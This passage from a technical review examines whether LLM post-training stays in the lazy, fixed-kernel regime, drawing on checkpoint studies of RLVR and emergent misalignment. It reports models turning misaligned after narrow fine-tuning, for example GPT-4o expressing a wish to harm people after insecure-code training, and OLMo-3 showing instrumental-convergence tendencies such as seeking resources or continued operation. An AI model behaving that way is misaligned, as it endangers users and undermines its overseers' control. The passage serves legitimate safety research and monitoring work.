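| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 |

The paper calls these updates *rank-1*, meaning that a matrix keeps moving in the same direction over time. That direction can itself be a full-rank matrix, so the term does not conflict with the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

The movement along each direction was nearly linear, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. But a random walk in millions of dimensions would give about 0.96 under the same analysis, because the method selects the direction with the most movement, and a random walk's movement along that direction follows a quarter of a sine wave. For one representative matrix, the leading direction accounted for 81 percent of the variation along the top five, whereas a random walk would give about 84 percent. The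 accuracy of the extrapolated models is much better evidence of a meaningful drift, since extending a random walk should not improve a model.

Extrapolation eventually fails. Extrapolating from only the first 50 steps of the Qwen3-8B run gave 84.7 percent accuracy at a predicted step 500 but 22.7 percent at step 1,000, far below the untrained model's accuracy. Using more steps did not always help. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy at a predicted step 1,000 was 73.6 percent when extrapolating from 75 steps but 50.9 percent from 125. A developer would therefore need to check the predictions for each model.

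Successful extrapolation shows that the path is roughly straight in time, but comparing two ways of extrapolating from the same two checkpoints can also test for laziness. One method extrapolates the weights and runs the resulting model, and the other extrapolates the output scores directly. In a fully lazy model, the scores are linear in the weights, so both methods should give identical predictions.

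*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* includes both methods as baselines. On MATH, extending the weights gave 70.4, 82.8 and 87.2 percent for the three models, while extending the scores gave 64.9, 79.2 and 81.8 percent. The gap suggests that the networks were not linear over the extrapolated distance. Differences in how the researchers set up the baselines could also contribute, so a proper test would compare the two methods' predictions token by token at the same extrapolation distance.

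### Rare digits and hard problems

Nguyen and colleagues connect laziness to a practical problem with RLVR, which helps more on easy questions than on hard ones. They call this *primacy bias*, a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. To study it under controlled conditions, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten MNIST digits, then continued training it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. Some digits were much more common than others in the first stage. At the skew used in their main comparison, the most common digit would make up about 41 percent of the examples and the rarest about 3 percent.

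The more uneven the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits with GRPO, and the fewer weights changed. The starting kernel also matched the rare digits' labels less well. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the network stayed in the lazy regime and had to leave it to make progress. But a low starting success rate can produce the same delay even if the kernel stays fixed.

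Their experiments on mathematics have the same ambiguity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, removed the problems it still never solved, and trained separate copies on problems of different difficulty. The copies trained on hard problems improved very little, but this could also be because they had few correct answers to learn from.

The extension of training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps is more informative. The linearized model began to diverge from the fine-tuned one, and accuracy on easier problems fell. However, among problems the original model had never solved, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose steadily. This suggests that RLVR can leave the lazy regime if training on difficult material lasts long enough. The missing baseline matters here too, because a model that moves further from its start will usually have a larger linearization error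 even if the linearized model still explains the same share of the change.

The benefits of training on hard problems were also modest. After 512 steps, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 1.1 points on OlympiadBench and by 0.2 points (one problem) on MATH-500, but fell by 0.9 points on a third benchmark. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems did less damage than training on the full dataset but still left the model below its starting level on two of the three benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run.

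### Long training and new abilities

The main challenge to the view that RLVR stays in the lazy regime comes from much longer runs. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its starting model could not. Zhu and colleagues say the released model was trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Other researchers have reported sudden gains from RL on very hard tasks.

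Not every long run has this effect. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains over the starting model, even with 128 attempts per problem, only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Model size can also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over its starting model on AIME once both had enough attempts, while a 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout.

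A new ability does not prove that training has left the lazy regime. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 99 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the problem will look impossible for it. Lazy training could raise that success rate by reweighting features that are already present. A model can also learn new features and use them only to solve familiar problems more reliably. For example, Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single most likely answer was correct only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but this does not show whether RL changed the model's features.

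Longer training can still improve a model in ways that a short run does not. When Du and colleagues continued their formatting-heavy run for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. In their runs, about 86 percent of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. A linearization test soon after the start could therefore miss changes that matter later.

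The two released ProRL models changed more of their weights than shorter runs from the same starting model. Zhu and colleagues found 36 to 38 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 46 to 54 percent in three other GRPO runs. But they found little rotation in the leading directions of the weight matrices, even after long training. This is compatible with either lazy training that moved the weights further or feature learning that left those directions mostly intact.

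Post-hoc linearization could help decide between the two. Nguyen and colleagues have linearized DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, which share a starting model with ProRL, but they do not report a result for ProRL. Measuring all three against the starting model on the same text would show whether the linearized model explains a smaller share of the change after 3,000 steps of training.

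## Checkpoint studies that look for stages

Finding out whether a model changed gradually or suddenly during fine-tuning requires checkpoints from the run, because comparing the starting and released models shows only the total change. Most checkpoint studies of fine-tuning concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave in situations far removed from those examples. For example, after GPT-4o learned to write code with hidden security flaws, it expressed a wish to harm people when answering unrelated questions.

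### The turn of a rank-1 adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported the best-known transition in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, so the whole weight change was one column vector B times one row vector A, and its direction was easy to follow. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated much of the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). According to them, Turner and colleagues saw the adapter's direction turn suddenly, the gradient norm reach a peak, and the model shift sharply from aligned to misaligned answers.

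Both studies looked for the turn with a local cosine. If v is the adapter's vector (A or B) and t the training step, the measure compares the way back to step t − 5 with the way forward to step t + 5:

cₜ = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

On a straight path the two displacements point in opposite directions, so c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

The measure c can also rise towards zero without a turn, if the vector's consistent movement slows while its random movement continues. Suppose that in five steps the vector moves a distance d in a consistent direction and a distance n at random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random displacements are nearly at right angles to each other and to the consistent movement, so c is about −d²/(d² + n²). This is close to −1 when d is much larger than n, and −0.5 when they are equal. Rao and colleagues left out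 displacements shorter than 0.0035, which removes the smallest movements but does not separate consistent movement from random movement.

The path can also bend in the lazy regime, but only to a limited extent. With a fixed kernel, squared error and very small steps, it bends when a fast component of the error has nearly vanished and slower ones dominate. Under these conditions, the local cosine always stays below zero. For it to reach even −0.5, the fastest component would have to shrink about 14-fold relative to the slowest within five steps. If the cosine rose to zero or above and noise could not explain it, that would be evidence against laziness. But it would not show that the network had learned new features, because an adapter's two factors can turn each other even if the network around them is linear. In Dayi and Chen's simulations, too, a low-rank direction turned well before the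 loss fell.

LoRA allows a simpler check, because only B moves in a fully lazy run. Rao and colleagues found similar patterns of movement in A and B, so A moved too. They do not report how far A moved relative to its initial norm, which would show whether the movement mattered.

### Alternating good and bad advice

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others trained on safe, then risky, then safe answers. One configuration followed Turner and colleagues, with a single rank-1 adapter and a scaling constant of 256. The other used rank-32 adapters on all the target modules, with a constant of 64. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o mini score them. An answer counted as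 misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The local cosine of the rank-1 adapter jumped near step 200 of the first phase of training on bad advice. In the two later phases it rose and fell repeatedly without that jump, and the swings grew as the cycles went on. The only clear peak in gradient size was near step 200, and Rao and colleagues consider it spurious. Misaligned answers had spiked as soon as training on bad advice began, so the jump did not mark the onset of misbehaviour.

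This fairly challenges the original report but does not cleanly refute it. The comparison is between the turn in the rank-1 adapter and misalignment rates from the rank-32 run, although Rao and colleagues say the drift looked similar in both. It also uses only eight questions. Even if all 400 answers were independent and the true rate stayed at 20 percent, the measured rate would vary by about two points from one checkpoint to the next, and answers to the same question are not independent.

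In the initial results, a good phase of five steps (40 examples of safe advice) sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another bad phase. Such lasting immunity would be hard to explain if fine-tuning were lazy. If the good and bad answers were different targets for the same inputs, a linearized model trained to convergence on squared error would end the third phase with exactly the weights it had after the first, and so would be misaligned again.

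But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again when trained on bad data, and they concluded that the apparent rapid realignment was largely an artefact. This also removes the evidence against lazy training that the model's apparent immunity to bad data might have provided.

### Misalignment after the task

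Several other studies have tried to determine more precisely when misalignment begins. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code for about 40 steps, using rank-32 LoRA. For each model, they trained a second copy on secure code so that they could subtract the damage caused by fine-tuning in general. They compared the two copies' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings at checkpoints throughout the run.

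Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task, and never less than 75 percent, by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

A fixed kernel can produce this order without any transition. If the error component for the coding task shrinks 50 times as fast as the one behind broad misalignment, then by the time the model has made 93 percent of the coding change, it has made only about 5 percent of the misalignment change. This difference in speed would also explain why a learning rate 0.03 times the original removed 76.5 percent of GPT-4o's misalignment but kept 97.7 percent of its task performance.

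The sharp growth in DeepSeek-V3.1 fits a fixed kernel less well, because under a fixed kernel each component moves fastest at the start. But the scores come from a judge rating sampled text, and they need not change in proportion to the log-probabilities. The onset also depends on the significance test, since a gradual change becomes significant only once it exceeds the noise.

Consistent misalignment appeared only in models above 200 billion parameters. If misalignment required feature learning, and if wider models fine-tuned more lazily, as the theory of natural tasks suggests, the largest models should have been the least affected. This is only a hint that at least one of those assumptions is wrong, because the learning rate also varied with the model.

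In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) found a much earlier onset with medical data. They scored a LoRA run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps. Made-up facts began to increase at step 2, and malicious answers at steps 14 to 16, or 3 to 4 percent of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly harmful data and 47 with strongly harmful data. With mathematical data, the first malicious answers came at steps 160 to 186, and the malice score stayed below 1.

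Park and colleagues' scoring avoids one source of artificial jumps by averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, instead of counting answers below a cut-off. But the rise occurs in the first few steps, when many runs are still increasing the learning rate. If the learning rate increased linearly over 20 steps, the first ten would contribute only about a quarter of the total accumulated over those steps, so a change proportional to that total would look like a delay followed by a rise. Park and colleagues also say that made-up facts appear 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers, which is hard to reconcile with the onsets they report, which are at most seven checkpoints apart.

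Misalignment may be only a small part of what changes. Arnold and Lörch (2025) broke down the behavioural change using *order parameters*, which in physics are quantities that track a system's change from one phase to another. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total shift and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in a model's outputs could therefore be mostly a change of style, which would also plausibly explain the effect of answer length in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

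### Activations before and during the drift

Behaviour is only indirect evidence about the kernel, but two studies looked inside the model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first found seven directions in the hidden activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Then, every ten steps of LoRA training, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

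Most of the movement lay along one combination of the seven traits, which explained 78.6 percent of the variation between runs. The direction changed little across LoRA ranks from 4 to 128, and full fine-tuning moved activations in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the drift is not specific to low-rank factors. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, a monitor trained on these measurements raised the alarm by the time misaligned answers passed 6 percent. An early alarm does not imply a hidden transition, since a smooth internal change will often be measurable before behaviour crosses a cut-off.

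The size of the movement is more relevant to whether fine-tuning stayed in the lazy regime. In two runs on Llama 3.1 8B, activations shifted by about 49 percent of their original length. Because the seven directions overlap, this figure can overstate the true shift by a factor of up to √7, but even then the shift would be about 19 percent, which is hard to call negligible.

However, the measure tracks an average over 115 prompts. If training adds the same vector to the activation for every prompt, the average moves, but the differences between prompts, which the kernel uses to tell inputs apart, stay the same. A large shift also does not imply misalignment. One of the two Llama runs gave misaligned answers 4 percent of the time and the other 29 percent.

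Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how malicious its answers would be afterward. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's activation and the average activation for the harmful training prompts. Prompts closer to that average drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores within bins of up to 20 prompts, so the method may predict single prompts less well.

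Li and colleagues in effect measured the similarity of activations, which is one of the two factors in a layer's kernel, so lazy training should produce this kind of relation. But a network that learns new features could also spread a behaviour between inputs whose activations were similar before fine-tuning. A stronger test would be to check whether the full kernel predicts the malicious answers better than activation similarity does, and whether the linearized model reproduces them.

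Their other results are evidence that fine-tuning does not flip one general switch. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent, even though the content stayed the same. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was similar to the one after training on bad financial advice (cosine 0.77) but nearly orthogonal to the one after training on insecure code (cosine −0.04).

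### Sudden gains under reinforcement learning

In the training curves of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment appeared after substantially fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. A fixed kernel could explain the difference, because a model trained by policy gradient learns little from answers it rarely gives.

The same feedback may explain part of the plateau that Sun and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in an invented programming language. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, those 768 attempts would produce less than one complete solution on average, and about 46 percent of steps would produce no complete solution to reward.

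One of their interventions supports this explanation. When they stored successful solutions and inserted up to three of them each time the same puzzle came up again, the sudden rise came earlier, although the model converged more slowly afterwards. Replaying successes makes the training signal less scarce without requiring any change in the kernel, so scarcity must have caused at least some of the delay.

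A second experiment suggests that the relation between tasks matters. The model practised on one of two puzzle families of similar difficulty before moving to the target puzzles, which involve finding a colour sequence in a longer one. It mastered the target almost completely after practising pattern matching, but not after practising treating colours as binary numbers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to structure shared between pattern matching and the target. The pretrained kernel might already contain that structure, or the model might have learned it during practice. Computing how similar the families are under the starting kernel would help distinguish these possibilities.

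Another jump appeared when a model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. It trained on six kinds of problem, with 1,000 examples of each, and was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. After a long stretch near zero, the success rate rose to about 70 percent around step 200. If the problems were unrelated, the model would normally learn them at different times and the average would rise more gradually, so progress on some of them probably helped with the others. The trained model also solved 60 to 70 percent of problems in several combinations that it had not practised, compared with almost none before training. A new shared feature would explain this, but so would a fixed kernel in which the six kinds of problem already had similar gradients.

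None of these studies reports kernel drift or a linearization test at the point of change, so the explanations in the table remain open.

| Reported change | Explanations that remain | Explanations that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of a rank-1 adapter (Turner and colleagues) | Feature learning, turning low-rank factors, noise in the local cosine | Policy-gradient feedback, since training was supervised |
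| Jump in misaligned answers (Rao and colleagues) | Feature learning, turning low-rank factors, a score with two cut-offs | Policy-gradient feedback |
| Misalignment after the coding task (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Feature learning, turning low-rank factors, a slow component of a fixed kernel, the significance test | Policy-gradient feedback |
| Malicious answers by step 16 (Park and colleagues) | Feature learning, turning low-rank factors, a rising learning rate | Policy-gradient feedback, a simple cut-off |
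| Late decline in alignment (Arnold and Lörch) | Feature learning, turning low-rank factors if they used an adapter, the choice of score | Policy-gradient feedback, if training was supervised |
| Sudden success on puzzles and simulations (Sun and colleagues) | Feature learning, policy-gradient feedback, a reward that requires every test to pass | None |

### Checkpoints from public post-training runs

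The developers of the OLMo models publish checkpoints from during post-training, so researchers can look for stages under realistic conditions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo-3 on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation. The model showed this tendency on 19 tasks after SFT, 29 after DPO and 35 at step 200 of RLVR. The count then fell to 17 at step 800 and 9 in the final release.

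The peak is less certain than the decline. The uncertainty range after DPO is about 28 to 49 percent of tasks, which includes the 46 percent at step 200. Between SFT and DPO, 18 tasks switched on and 8 switched off. A real rise and fall would still be compatible with a fixed kernel, because a fast component of training can raise an output that a slower one later lowers.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared what a model could recall from its context with what a *probe*, a small classifier trained on its activations, could read out. In OLMo-2-7B, SFT made by far the largest change, cutting recall failures from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. DPO then reduced them to 49, and RLVR to 48. In a separate GRPO run on code with OLMo-3-7B, recall under a heavy load fell from 59 to 51 percent over 2,400 steps, while the probe's accuracy had no detectable trend.

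The GRPO result does not establish that the representations stayed the same and only their use changed, because the probe, refitted at each checkpoint, could have adapted to a rotation of the activations. A short transition could also have fallen between the run's five checkpoints.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* tracked the effective rank of representations in the Tülu 3.1 models, a measure of how evenly their variation spreads over different directions. The effective rank changed differently under SFT, DPO and RLVR. However, these are stages in the developer's recipe, and each brings a new objective and new data, so a change at the boundary between them is not a stagewise transition within a run.

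*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports sharp changes in capability under DPO as β varies, the setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. Two runs with slightly different values of β can end with very different capabilities even if each model changes smoothly during training.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers who study pretraining have a more principled tool for finding stages, the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. If the volume of nearby parameter settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, the LLC is λ. When the data determine all d parameters of a model, its LLC is d/2, and every direction in parameter space that the data leave undetermined lowers it.

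Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide the pretraining of a small language model into five stages, listed in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). The model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. Next it began to form attention heads that look at the previous token, and then *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The main change in the fifth stage is unknown.

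A similar series of LLC estimates could help test whether post-training is lazy. In a linearized model with squared error, the loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the LLC would be the same wherever training settled. A clear change in the LLC between two plateaus would then be evidence against a fixed kernel. No such series appears to have been published for SFT, preference training or RLVR.

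One obstacle is the estimator, which samples weights around the trained ones. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that, with standard settings, the sampling moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. When the sampling is restricted enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the restriction.

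The LLC of a LoRA adapter depends on the product BA as well as on the network. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimated it for adapters after training, not at successive checkpoints. For rank-8 adapters on single layers of RoBERTa-base, a standard formula for low-rank models gives 6,112, but their estimates were all below 256 and differed strongly between layers. Because they linearized the network in advance, the experiment could not test whether ordinary fine-tuning is lazy.

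Another of their experiments did track how well linearization held during training, but in much smaller networks. They trained a four-layer network and a two-block transformer on upright handwritten digits, then used LoRA to adapt one module at a time to digits rotated by 25 degrees. At each step, they calculated the error as the difference between the actual change in output and the change the linearized model predicted, divided by the actual change. Predicting no change would give an error of exactly 1, a baseline that the tests on released RLVR models lack.

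The prediction error was small early in training but grew steadily to order 1, faster in some layers than in others. Ferry and colleagues computed the prediction from the full update BA, so the error cannot come from multiplying B and A, and it shows that the networks gradually left the lazy regime.
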